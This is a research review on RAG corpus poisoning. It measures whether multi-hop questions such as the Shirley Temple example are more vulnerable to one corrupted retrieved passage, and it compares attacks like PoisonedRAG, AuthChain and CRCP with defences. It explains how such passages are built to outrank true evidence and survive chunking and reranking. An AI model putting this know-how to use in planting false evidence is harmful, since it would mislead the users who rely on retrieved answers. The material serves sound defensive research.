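# Robustness of multi-hop question answering to a single corrupted retrieved passage

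## Multi-hop questions, retrieval and the one-passage attack

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a large language model and a searchable collection of documents, called the corpus. The system looks up passages that seem relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which writes the answer. Developers adopted the method because a model's knowledge ends with its training data and models sometimes invent facts. Search engines that show a written answer above their links work this way.

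Outsiders can often add text to the corpus, and a false passage that reaches the model may change its answer. Multi-hop questions are a particular concern because answering them correctly requires facts from two or more passages, while a single false passage can supply a complete answer.

### From question to answer

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) uses a slightly different wording of the question "Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold?" as a worked example. A RAG system handles this question in two stages.

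The first stage belongs to the retriever, a program that scores every passage in the corpus against the question. Many retrievers turn each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage $T$ for a question $Q$ as

$$S(Q,T)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the embeddings and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a measure of closeness such as the dot product. Older retrievers count shared words instead. Either way, the retriever keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, follow common practice in setting *k* to 5 and 10.

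In the second stage, the system joins an instruction, the question and the *k* passages into one text, and the model writes an answer from it. The score measures only how well a passage fits the question, and neither stage of this basic design checks whether the passage is true.

For the running example, the system needs two passages. One describes *Kiss and Tell*, a 1945 comedy with Shirley Temple as Corliss Archer. The other is about Temple, who later served as United States ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia and as Chief of Protocol. Temple is the bridge entity because she links the film to the office, and the question does not name her. Both passages are gold passages, meaning that the benchmark marks them as needed, and the one about Temple is the answer-bearing passage.

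The benchmark mixes these two passages with eight distractors, which *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (2020) prints in full. The distractors cover Janet Waldo, who played Corliss Archer on the radio, and several offices unrelated to the film, such as the British Lord High Treasurer and the Indian village accountant. A passage on the film's 1949 sequel also mentions Temple, which gives the first link in the chain a little extra support. Only one of the ten passages mentions her government posts.

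### Single-hop, bridge and comparison questions

"What government position was held by Shirley Temple?" is a single-hop question because it names the person and one passage answers it. The running example asks for the same fact but identifies her through the film instead of by name.

A comparison question has a different shape. "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" needs a passage on each man, yet it names both, so the retriever can look for the two passages independently. Samadi and Rafiei (2023), in *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions*, put the difference in terms of probabilities. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two passages that a question $q$ needs, the chance of retrieving both is

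$$P(c_1\mid q)\times P(c_2\mid q)$$

for a comparison question, and

$$P(c_1\mid q)\times P(c_2\mid q,c_1)$$

for a bridge question. The second formula assumes that the system has read $c_1$ before it looks for $c_2$. A system that searches only once has no such help, and must find the passage about Temple from a question about Corliss Archer.

Kumar measured the probability that a gold passage outscores a distractor, where 0.5 is chance. With embedding similarity on 543 bridge questions, this probability was 0.927 for the gold passage without the answer but only 0.796 for the one containing it. On comparison questions, it was about 0.97 for both kinds of gold passage.

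Real questions do not always fit one type. Samadi and Rafiei looked for rare words shared by a question and its gold passages, and found a pure bridge pattern in about 20% of one benchmark's training questions. In 63%, the question shared enough words with both passages that a retriever might reach either one directly.

That benchmark is HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the source of the running example. Crowd workers wrote its roughly 113,000 questions from Wikipedia paragraphs. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 192,606 questions generated from templates. Some of these combine a bridge with a comparison, for instance by asking which of two films has the director who was born first. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chained single-hop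 questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops.

For single-hop questions, experimenters often use Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. They also use *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), which has 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. *TriviaQA* describes its questions as relatively complex and compositional, so the single-hop label fits them only loosely.

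### The attacker and the corrupted passage

The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, called the target answer, then writes or alters a passage to make the system give that answer. In most studies, the attacker adds a new passage and leaves the genuine ones unchanged. Altering a genuine passage can do more damage on a multi-hop question. For example, changing the Temple passage would replace the only true statement of her posts with a false one.

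Studies differ in how much the attacker knows and controls, and a defence faces a much easier test against the weakest attackers. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the corpus or query the model, and who may or may not know the retriever. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer, which they can get by asking the system beforehand. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker full knowledge, including how the defence works, and lets them choose where the corrupted passage ranks.

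Later studies most often reuse PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues. Its corrupted passage must meet two conditions. The retriever has to select it, so part of the text closely matches the question. The model also has to give the attacker's target answer when it reads that passage alone, so the rest of the text asserts that answer. For a multi-hop question, this means the corrupted passage supplies a complete answer by itself, while the true passages do so only when combined.

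The best-known PoisonedRAG results, however, come from its default setting, which planted five passages per question, rather than one, in a system that retrieved five. On HotpotQA the retriever returned essentially all of the planted passages, so the model PaLM 2 saw almost no genuine evidence in the test where the attack reached its reported 99% success rate.

There are good reasons to study attacks that corrupt exactly one passage. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra passage takes effort and raises the risk of detection. They also had a language model judge the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries, and most queries had fewer than three relevant passages, so five planted passages would usually far outnumber the genuine support. Xiang and colleagues argue that in web search an attacker may push one malicious site up the rankings but is unlikely to control all the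 top results, so their main experiments corrupt one passage in ten.

Attackers can more easily add text to an openly edited corpus. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and *One Shot Dominance* (2025), which presents a one-passage attack on multi-hop questions, treats open editing as the obvious way to insert the passage. Assuming only one corrupted passage is still modest, because someone who controls several websites can plant several, and a defence that withstands one may fail against three.

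Experimenters place the corrupted passage in one of two ways. In an in-corpus attack, they add it to the corpus, and it reaches the model only if the retriever ranks it among the top *k* passages. In an in-set attack, they put it directly among the retrieved passages. Dekel and colleagues use the in-set version for their main results because it isolates the model's response from the retriever's. But an in-set success rate doesn't account for cases in which the retriever would have missed the corrupted passage, so it tends to overstate how often the attack would succeed in a live system.

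The choice matters more for multi-hop questions. With *k* fixed, a corrupted passage that is retrieved displaces a genuine one. Kumar's scores suggest that on a bridge question, the gold passage containing the answer often ranks below the other gold passage, so it is more likely to drop out of the top *k*. An in-set experiment that keeps both gold passages in place cannot show this effect.

False evidence also differs from injected instructions. An injected instruction is a command hidden in a passage, such as one to ignore the user's request, and a defender can look for text that addresses the model instead of informing the reader. False evidence is a claim about the world written as ordinary reference text. The system is designed to use such claims, and a filter for commands won't detect them. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors found injected instructions with very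 few errors, and give this as one reason to plant false knowledge instead. This report is about robustness to false evidence.

### Measuring success and failure

Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Researchers measure it without an attack, to see how much a defence lowers it in normal use, and again under attack. Attack success rate is the share of questions for which the system gives the target answer. Accuracy under attack and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a system can give a wrong answer that isn't the target. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) prints a response to the running example that correctly identifies Shirley Temple but wrongly gives her post as Chief of Staff, even though there were no retrieved passages and no attacker.

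Imagine ten multi-hop questions, each with one corrupted passage, and two defences that both cut the attack success rate from 60% to 10%.

| | Correct | Target answer | Other wrong answer | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3 | 6 | 1 | 30% | 60% |
| Defence A | 3 | 1 | 6 | 30% | 10% |
| Defence B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 10% |

Defence A reduces the number of successful attacks by five but doesn't increase the number of correct answers. This could happen if the defence removes both the corrupted passage and the Temple passage, and the model then picks some other office from the distractors. The two defences would look equal in a study that reported only attack success.

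Dekel and colleagues report a real result close to defence A. In one test, they gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model HotpotQA questions with ten passages each. Changing how the model reads passages cut attack success from 76% to 33%, but accuracy rose only from 9% to 15%. They suggest that some answers changed from the attacker's target to other wrong answers, which came from genuine passages or the model's memory.

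The numbers also depend on how a study matches answers. Zou and colleagues count a success when the target answer appears anywhere in the model's output, and Dekel and colleagues score both accuracy and attack success in much the same way. An output that mentions both answers, perhaps to reject one of them, can therefore count as both a correct answer and a successful attack. A correct answer worded differently from the answer key counts as wrong. If the key for the running example lists only "Chief of Protocol", "ambassador to Ghana" fails, although the Temple passage supports it. Matching is even less reliable for yes-or-no comparison questions, because a literal search for "no" will find it inside "known".

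Zou and colleagues checked their rule against human judgement on Natural Questions and found gaps of at most eight percentage points. Gaps of that size are tolerable for an attack that succeeds nine times in ten, but they could hide the difference between two similar defences. Small success rates should also be compared with a baseline, because 6% of HotpotQA questions still counted as successes when the same team planted only copies of the question, with no false claim.

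All these figures come from particular attacks, and a better attack might lower accuracy further. Certified accuracy doesn't depend on the attack used. It is the share of questions for which the designers can prove that the answer stays correct whatever text a stated number of corrupted passages contain. Suppose defence A came with such a proof, against one corrupted passage, for two of its three correct answers. Its certified accuracy would be 20%. Its accuracy under the worst possible single passage would then lie between 20%, the minimum guaranteed by the proof, and 30%, its accuracy under the attack in the experiment.

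## Are multi-hop questions more vulnerable? The measurements

Researchers disagree about whether multi-hop questions are easier or harder to attack. *TRIS* (2026) presents a defence and attributes most of the HotpotQA attacks that got past it to corrupted passages that imitated genuine ones. It says multi-hop questions make this problem worse because "a poison need only corrupt one hop". *One Shot Dominance* instead starts from the premise that earlier attacks worked only on simple questions and that multi-hop questions are an obstacle for the attacker.

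An argument from probability favours the *TRIS* view. If each hop goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $h$ hops goes wrong is

$$1-(1-p)^h.$$

With $p=0.3$, this is 30% for one hop and about 66% for three. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an attack that keeps every statement true and changes only which ones stand out. The attacked systems search again after each hop, so each hop can introduce a new error.

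But when a corrupted passage states a complete answer and the system searches only once, the model either adopts that answer or doesn't, so extra hops give the passage no extra chances. The formula also counts errors that don't lead to the target answer. Finding out whether multi-hop questions are more vulnerable therefore requires measurements on undefended systems given one corrupted passage.

### Higher attack success on HotpotQA

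The largest comparison comes from Dekel and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. All three sets shared a corpus of about 21 million Wikipedia passages. In each in-set test, the team put one PoisonedRAG passage among the five that the model read. They scored the answers by string match and, for the smaller models, also used another language model as a judge. These are the attack success rates without a defence:

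| Model and scoring rule | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, string match | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| Llama-8B, model judge | 73% | 44% | 53% |
| Llama-70B, string match | 59% | 42% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, string match | 84% | 81% | 51% |

HotpotQA has the highest rate in every row. In the first row it leads Natural Questions by 27 points, with a margin of sampling error of about four points. In the judged test, HotpotQA was highest in all nine combinations of three small models and three retrievers, 12 to 20 points above Natural Questions and 25 to 31 above TriviaQA. The two single-hop sets swap places when the judge replaces string matching, so at least some gaps between benchmarks depend on the scoring rule.

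The table shows nearly equal results on the two benchmarks for Qwen3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the share of answers containing only the target may differ greatly. On TriviaQA, 81% of its answers contained the target and 80% contained the correct answer, so at least 61% contained both and at most 20% contained the target alone. On HotpotQA, where accuracy was 33%, up to 67% could have contained the target alone. The team also dropped questions on which the model ran out of space before answering, and those may have been harder than average.

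In an in-corpus version of the Llama-8B test, attack success was 67% on HotpotQA, 45% on TriviaQA and 32% on Natural Questions. Compared with the original test, the rate hardly changed on HotpotQA but fell by nine points on Natural Questions, perhaps because the retriever missed more of the corrupted passages there. Retrieval alone can therefore account for part of the gap between datasets in an in-corpus test.

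Smaller studies show the same tendency less consistently. *One Shot Dominance* reports in-corpus tests of six models on 100 questions per benchmark. Its own attack, AuthChain, succeeded on average for 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 77.8% from Natural Questions, and 81.5% from MS-MARCO, a single-hop set that uses web documents. All six models were more vulnerable on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions.

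However, AuthChain's design may favour HotpotQA. The passages AuthChain writes reproduce the entities and relationships in the question, and a multi-hop question usually has more of them. The retriever also returned the corrupted passage for 98% of the questions in HotpotQA but 94% of those in Natural Questions. Dividing each success rate by its retrieval rate narrows the gap from nine points to six.

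With one PoisonedRAG passage instead, the same six models averaged about 60% on HotpotQA and 56% on Natural Questions. Three of them were more vulnerable on Natural Questions: GPT-4 (51% versus 49%), Llama3-70B (64% versus 60%) and DeepSeek-V3 (67% versus 63%). These results don't fit the paper's premise that the older method works only on simple questions. They also give little support to the idea that multi-hop questions are much easier to attack.

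Zhang and colleagues tested four GPT models, again with 100 questions per benchmark and one corrupted passage per question. When the attacker wrote PoisonedRAG passages without access to the retriever, the attack success rate was 6 to 19 points higher on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions for all four models. When the attacker could tune the passage using the retriever's parameters, the rate was higher on Natural Questions for two of them. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the target answer on 75% of Natural Questions and 57% of HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 67% and 66%.

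The team's own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded so often on both benchmarks that there was little room for a difference between them. Against GPT-4o, though, one of its two versions succeeded 89% of the time on Natural Questions and 84% on the other benchmark.

Results for the same attack also vary between papers. *One Shot Dominance* reports 54% attack success on HotpotQA, while Zhang and colleagues report 67%, although both used GPT-4o, the same retriever and one PoisonedRAG passage per question. That 13-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between benchmarks.

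### Answers that matched before the attack

None of these rates leave out answers that would have matched the target anyway. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, checked for this by running the same questions with and without an attack. They used Llama-3-8B with five retrieved passages and added one PoisonedRAG passage per question to the corpus. Their counts, out of 100 questions per benchmark, were:

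| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the target, under attack | 60 | 64 |
| Contains the target, no attack | 17 | 2 |
| Contains the target only under attack | 46 | 62 |
| Endorses the target under attack, by model judge | 35 | 42 |

Natural Questions is 16 points more vulnerable than HotpotQA when answers that already contained the target without a corrupted passage are excluded. There were 17 such answers for HotpotQA and 2 for Natural Questions, and including them makes the two benchmarks look almost equally vulnerable. Natural Questions is also more vulnerable by the judge's measure, which counts only answers that endorse the target, not those that merely mention it.

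The samples are too small for the reversal to be more than suggestive. The margin of error on a difference between two sets of 100 questions is about 14 points, so the 16-point gap barely exceeds it. The true margin is probably wider, because the questions shared injected passages in groups of ten. The 7-point gap measured by the judge is well within the margin, and the judge also gave no clear verdict on 9 HotpotQA answers and 11 Natural Questions answers.

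Mistral-7B gave a similar result. The attack raised the number of answers containing the target from 19 to 80 on HotpotQA and from 5 to 72 on Natural Questions, increases of 61 and 67. On their own, the counts under attack would support the common claim, but the increase was smaller on HotpotQA.

Subtracting the matches that occurred without an attack also changes the comparison between model sizes. On HotpotQA, the attack increased the number of answers matching the target by 49 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (from 8 to 57) and by 43 for the 8-billion-parameter version (from 17 to 60). The larger model looks slightly less robust by this measure, but slightly more robust if only the totals under attack are compared.

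HotpotQA's question types probably explain some of the chance matches. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the target has to be "no", and every wrong "no" counts as a success for the attacker. If a question asks which of two films came out first, the obvious target is the later film, and a correct answer that explains the order of release will name it too. If a question asks for a person's name, a system that makes a mistake has thousands of possible wrong answers and will rarely give the target by chance.

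Comparing each answer with a clean run only partly solves this problem. Suppose the corrupted passage pushes a gold passage out of the top five, and the model then guesses "no" after answering "yes" in the clean run. The answer now matches the target because of the attack, even if the false claim itself had no effect on the model's output.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report stronger evidence against the common claim that multi-hop questions are more vulnerable. They also excluded target answers that the model already gave without the attack, and they used a model to judge the answers. Across five one-passage attacks and four small models, Natural Questions was more vulnerable than HotpotQA in 19 of 20 comparisons, by up to 20 points, and the two tied in the remaining one. With Llama-3-8B, AuthChain succeeded on 83% of Natural Questions and 69% of HotpotQA questions. *One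 Shot Dominance* found the opposite order for the same attack and model, with 76% on Natural Questions and 85% on HotpotQA.

The set-up was far from a normal RAG system, though. For these two benchmarks, the corpus contained only the gold passages for the sampled questions (200 for HotpotQA and at most 127 for Natural Questions) and one corrupted passage per question. A real corpus has millions of passages. About two of the five retrieved passages were corrupted, so the model often also read false passages written for other questions. HotpotQA questions also had two gold passages each, while most of the Natural Questions had only one.

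The results also varied between runs. In the main test with Llama-3-8B, the ToxicRAG attack succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions questions and 80% of HotpotQA questions. In a separate run with the same stated settings, the rates were 71% and 70%, which reduced the gap from eight points to one.

### Other differences between the benchmarks

HotpotQA and Natural Questions differ in more than the number of hops. One possible difference is how often the system answers correctly before any attack. Let $a$ be that share of questions, $s_1$ the attack success rate on them, and $s_0$ the rate on the rest. Then

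$$\text{attack success rate} = a\,s_1+(1-a)\,s_0.$$

If two hypothetical benchmarks both have $s_1=0.4$ and $s_0=0.8$, questions of the same kind resist the attack equally well in both. The attack success rate is 48% if the system normally answers 80% of the first benchmark correctly, and 64% if it normally answers only 40% of the second correctly. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the system's accuracy without the attack.

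The available figures don't show how large this effect is in practice. Llama-8B answered 78% of HotpotQA questions correctly when Dekel and colleagues gave it only the gold passages, with no attack, but they ran this test only on HotpotQA. Dahal and Xiong checked 200 other questions from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions without an attack. Of the answers their judge could decide on, it marked 87 of 120 (72.5%) correct on HotpotQA and 92 of 134 (69%) on Natural Questions. HotpotQA was no harder by this measure, although the judge couldn't decide on a large share of the answers.

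Retrieval quality has a clearer effect. Dahal and Xiong also grouped their HotpotQA results by how much of the gold evidence was among the five passages. The target appeared in 10 of 21 answers (48%) when all of the evidence was there, 31 of 57 (54%) when some was missing, and 19 of 22 (86%) when there was none. The groups are small, and questions with missing evidence may be harder for other reasons. Still, only 21 of the 100 questions reached the model with all their evidence, so in most cases the corrupted passage was not competing with a complete chain of true ones.

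The same effect appears when the questions stay fixed and the retriever changes. In the in-set tests by Dekel and colleagues, changing the retriever altered only the genuine passages. Replacing E5, their best retriever, with Contriever raised judged attack success on Llama-8B from 73% to 81% on HotpotQA and by ten points on each single-hop set. A benchmark on which retrieval works badly can therefore look vulnerable regardless of the number of hops.

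Retrieval also tends to get worse as the number of hops grows. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) measured this on 2,417 MuSiQue questions without an attacker. The retrieved passages contained the fact needed for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. In 27.3% of all steps, the system retrieved the gold passage but the passage lacked the required fact. Counting gold passages can therefore overstate how much true evidence the model has.

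The effect of memorised knowledge is harder to separate out. In *One Shot Dominance*, GPT-3.5 could answer 118 of 600 HotpotQA questions without retrieved passages, and a model that can answer from memory may be less likely to accept a false answer. This may help explain the low attack success on TriviaQA, since language models have probably memorised a lot of trivia. In the string-matched tests by Dekel and colleagues, accuracy under attack rose from 54% with Llama-8B to 69% with Llama-70B on TriviaQA, but only from 15% to 23% on HotpotQA. Larger models have usually memorised more facts, but they may also be better at interpreting the passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

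Knowing the final fact may not be enough to reject a false answer to a bridge question. A model could know every post Shirley Temple held and still accept a false answer because it doesn't know that she played Corliss Archer.

### The effect of hop count

A direct test would vary the number of hops while holding the attack, the model and the quality of the retrieved evidence fixed. No published study appears to have done this with a single corrupted passage. Splitting MuSiQue's results by hop count would not isolate the effect of extra hops, because retrieval quality also falls steeply as the hop count rises.

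In existing measurements, one corrupted passage often defeats an undefended system on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. HotpotQA usually has the higher attack success rate when researchers use standard PoisonedRAG passages and don't subtract earlier matches, but these measurements don't establish that the extra hop is the cause.

The results from Dekel and colleagues are the best evidence for a real difference, because their samples were ten times larger than the others and the order held across models and retrievers. It is unknown how much of their gap would remain after a comparison with clean runs. Dahal and Xiong found 15 more chance matches per 100 questions on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions. If the same were true of Dekel and colleagues' test, the 27-point gap for Llama-8B under string matching would shrink to about 12 points, and differences in retrieval could explain some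 of the rest.

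## How one passage outweighs a chain of evidence

Benchmark comparisons measure how often an attack succeeds but don't explain why. A corrupted passage may have three advantages over a chain of true ones. It can match the whole question, while each true passage matches only part of it. The correct final answer may have little support among the retrieved passages. And the model can take the false answer from a single passage without combining several. Researchers have tested all three, though rarely with exactly one corrupted passage against a complete chain of true ones.

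### A full match against partial ones

The question in the running example is about a film role and a government position. The passage on *Kiss and Tell* covers the role but no government position. The passage on Shirley Temple covers her positions and her years as a child star but doesn't mention the film. A corrupted passage can cover the film, the role and a false position, and nothing else.

A toy calculation shows the effect on retrieval. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers: one for the film and role, one for government positions, and one for the rest of Temple's life. The question would be $q=(1,1,0)$. A retriever that uses cosine similarity would score a passage $t$ as

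$$\cos(q,t)=\frac{q\cdot t}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Kiss and Tell* | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| Shirley Temple | (0, 1, 1) | 0.50 |
| Corrupted | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none of them matches a topic this neatly, so only the order of the passages matters here. The Temple passage comes last partly because it covers her childhood career. Without that material, it would score 0.71, the same as the film passage.

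*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports this kind of dilution in real retrievers, which favoured a single sentence of evidence over the same sentence followed by the rest of its document. This is probably because a retriever compresses the whole text into one embedding, so unrelated content weakens the part that matters. The experiment didn't involve corrupted passages, but an attacker writing for one question has no reason to include anything unrelated, so a corrupted passage could benefit from the same preference.

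A bridge question may contain almost nothing that helps the retriever find the second passage. One of Samadi and Rafiei's examples asks for the birth year of the actor who co-starred with Sidney Poitier in *Little Nikita*. The passage about the film names River Phoenix, and the passage about Phoenix gives the year.

They use $1/P(c\mid q)$ as the expected number of passages a system retrieves before it reaches passage $c$ from question $q$. If this probability were 0.1 for the Temple passage, the system would need about ten passages, and a search with *k* = 5 would miss it more often than not. If having Temple's name raised the probability to 0.5, two passages would be enough. The retriever doesn't need Temple's name to find a corrupted passage that names the film and the role.

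This argument applies mainly to pure bridge questions, which are a minority in HotpotQA. On a comparison question, each true passage covers only half the question. A corrupted passage may therefore still rank first, but it is less likely to leave the model without the true evidence. Samadi and Rafiei also found that a single passage could answer some HotpotQA questions, and for those the difference between a partial and a full match largely disappears.

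Single-hop questions can have poor matches too. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the number of episodes in a season of *Chicago Fire*. The best genuine match, a note about television ratings that didn't contain the answer, scored 1.22, while a corrupted passage scored 1.41.

The same team planted five corrupted passages per question in full-size corpora and tested five retrievers. At least one corrupted passage ranked first for 83% to 98% of the questions in HotpotQA and 47% to 88% of those in Natural Questions, depending on the retriever. The rate was higher on HotpotQA with every retriever. A single corrupted passage would rank first less often, because the attacker would have one chance per question instead of five.

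Su and colleagues repeated the test with passages produced in the same way but giving the correct answer. One of these ranked first for 90% to 100% of HotpotQA questions and 67% to 90% of Natural Questions, slightly more often than the false passages did. The advantage therefore comes from writing a passage for a particular question, whether or not the passage is true.

Tests with one corrupted passage also suggest that such a passage reaches the top five retrieved passages more easily on HotpotQA. *One Shot Dominance* tested a reduced version of its AuthChain attack that kept the authority signals but removed the step that makes the passage cover every part of the question. The retriever still returned the reduced passage for 99% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 65% of Natural Questions and 68% of MS-MARCO questions. The full attack's average success on HotpotQA was 89% with reworded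 questions and 87% with the originals, so the attack doesn't depend on copying the user's exact words.

However, whether corrupted passages rank first more often on HotpotQA or Natural Questions can depend on the retriever. Lu and colleagues found that they did so more often on HotpotQA for all five attacks tested, with rates of 92% on HotpotQA and 65% on Natural Questions for AuthChain. When they tried their own attack with three other retrievers, all three ranked a corrupted passage first more often on Natural Questions. With one of them, the rates were 37% on HotpotQA and 73% on Natural Questions. These rates also count corrupted passages written for other questions, and the corpora were small, so neither result is strong evidence about a full-size system.

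A high rank doesn't guarantee success either. In these tests, AuthChain ranked first more often on HotpotQA but changed fewer answers there. Even when the model receives the false claim, it may still base its answer on other evidence.

### Chunking and reranking

Many systems divide documents into short pieces (chunking), and the retriever scores each piece separately. A second model then reads the question together with each retrieved piece and reorders the pieces (reranking). Only the highest-ranked pieces reach the model that writes the answer.

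In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three existing attacks and their own new attack, CRCP, with and without these steps. The table gives attack success on HotpotQA across six language models.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 86–89% | 15–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–92% | 15–17% |
| Joint-GCG | 89–94% | 27–37% |
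| CRCP | 91–95% | 90–95% |

The extra steps nearly neutralised PoisonedRAG. GPT-4o's accuracy was 49% under that attack and 50% without an attack. Some of the remaining 15% to 17% may be chance matches, which Dahal and Xiong found at a similar rate on HotpotQA. Results on Natural Questions were similar, so the protection wasn't specific to multi-hop questions.

Chunking weakens older attacks because it can separate the text that matches the question from the text that contains the false claim. Nie and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions by dividing the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP.

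CRCP survives because each chunk makes sense by itself and contains an answer, which rerankers favour. It is less clear which part of its design matters most. Nie and colleagues report that removing the part that keeps each chunk coherent cut attack success from 92% to 43% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. Removing the part that accounts for the reranker cut it only to 56%, although they call that part the most important.

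Reranking could therefore help a well-designed attack on a bridge question. A true passage can also answer a single-hop question by itself, but no single true passage answers the question in the running example. The Temple passage lists her positions without connecting her to Corliss Archer, so a reranker that judges each passage alone may score it too low to keep. This is an inference, because the experiment measured answers, not the ranks of the true passages. The experiment also allowed the attacker a limited number of documents rather than exactly one.

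### How many passages support the last hop

Suppose the model reads five passages, one of them corrupted. A popular single-hop fact, such as a country's capital, may appear in all four uncorrupted passages. In the running example, only the Temple passage states the correct answer.

| Question | State the correct answer | State the false answer | State neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular single-hop fact | 4 | 1 | 0 |
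| Running example | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Running example without the Temple passage | 0 | 1 | 4 |

If $m$ true passages state the answer and one corrupted passage contradicts them, the false answer has $1/(m+1)$ of the direct support, which is 20% when $m=4$, 50% when $m=1$ and 100% when $m=0$. These shares show how little true evidence may contradict the false claim at the last hop, but they aren't predicted success rates, because a language model doesn't simply count passages.

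The four-to-one case overstates the redundancy of single-hop questions, at least in benchmarks. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge the top five passages for 100 Natural Questions queries and found that, for most queries, only one passage supported the correct answer. For those queries, a corrupted passage competes with a single correct one, as in the running example. Redundancy may depend more on how popular a fact is than on whether the question is single-hop or multi-hop, which would help explain why the benchmark comparisons are so inconsistent.

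*One Shot Dominance* tests redundancy more directly. The researchers took the 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, replaced the correct answers in genuine documents with false ones, and then added more and more documents that contained the correct answer. A second version of each false document also had authority signals, such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date. The table shows attack success averaged over three GPT models.

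| Share of true documents | False answer only | With authority signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 61% |
| 67% | 13% | 45% |
| 75% | 9% | 45% |

These shares correspond to one, two and three true documents for each false one. Going from one true document to three cut the plain version's success rate by almost three quarters. The rate for the version with authority signals fell at first but then stayed at 45%, so a majority of true documents doesn't always outweigh a false one. Because GPT-3.5 could already answer the questions from memory, the models could also use memory to reject the false documents, and redundancy might help less on unfamiliar questions.

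True evidence may help a model resist a corrupted passage even when that evidence comes from outside the retrieved passages. When the same researchers put three rounds of related conversation before each question, AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. They suspect that the conversation supplied evidence for the correct answer.

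Retrieving more genuine passages may do little to offset a corrupted one. In December 2024, Su and colleagues combined one corrupted passage with a growing number of genuine ones. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose between a correct answer, a false answer and "I don't know". Their scores stayed nearly flat as the number of genuine passages grew, on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The team suggested that the number of corrupted passages matters more than their share of the total.

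Another explanation is that few of the added passages contained the answer. When GPT-4 read only the highest-scoring genuine passage for each HotpotQA question, it chose "I don't know" 33% of the time, compared with 7% when it had no passage. In the running example, an extra passage about the British Lord High Treasurer would make the corrupted passage one of six instead of one of five, but would not support the correct answer.

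Later results fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues increased *k* from 5 to 30 on Natural Questions and found that most attacks remained highly effective, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. Lu and colleagues varied *k* from 5 to 100 and found that the trend differed between attacks, although a larger *k* could also add more corrupted passages in their set-up.

Adding passages that state the correct answer has a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues created expanded versions of five benchmarks by adding either 5 or 30 such passages for each question. These are their HotpotQA results for PoisonedRAG, with an attacker who had no access to the retriever:

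| | Original | 5 added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 13% | 64% | 88% |
| Corrupted passages in the top five | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The last row follows from the benchmark's retrieval score, which combines the share of the top five passages that are corrupted with the share of planted passages that the retriever found. The score is 1.00 on the original HotpotQA, which is possible only if the attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned all of them. The original condition therefore contained no genuine evidence. The improvement comes partly from true passages pushing corrupted ones out of the top five, so it doesn't show how well a model resists one corrupted passage in its context.

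An attack's success also depends on how persuasive its corrupted passages are, not just on how many are retrieved. With 5 true passages added, one version of the CorruptRAG attack averaged fewer corrupted passages in the top five (1.8) than PoisonedRAG, but it succeeded on 47% of questions, compared with 20% for PoisonedRAG.

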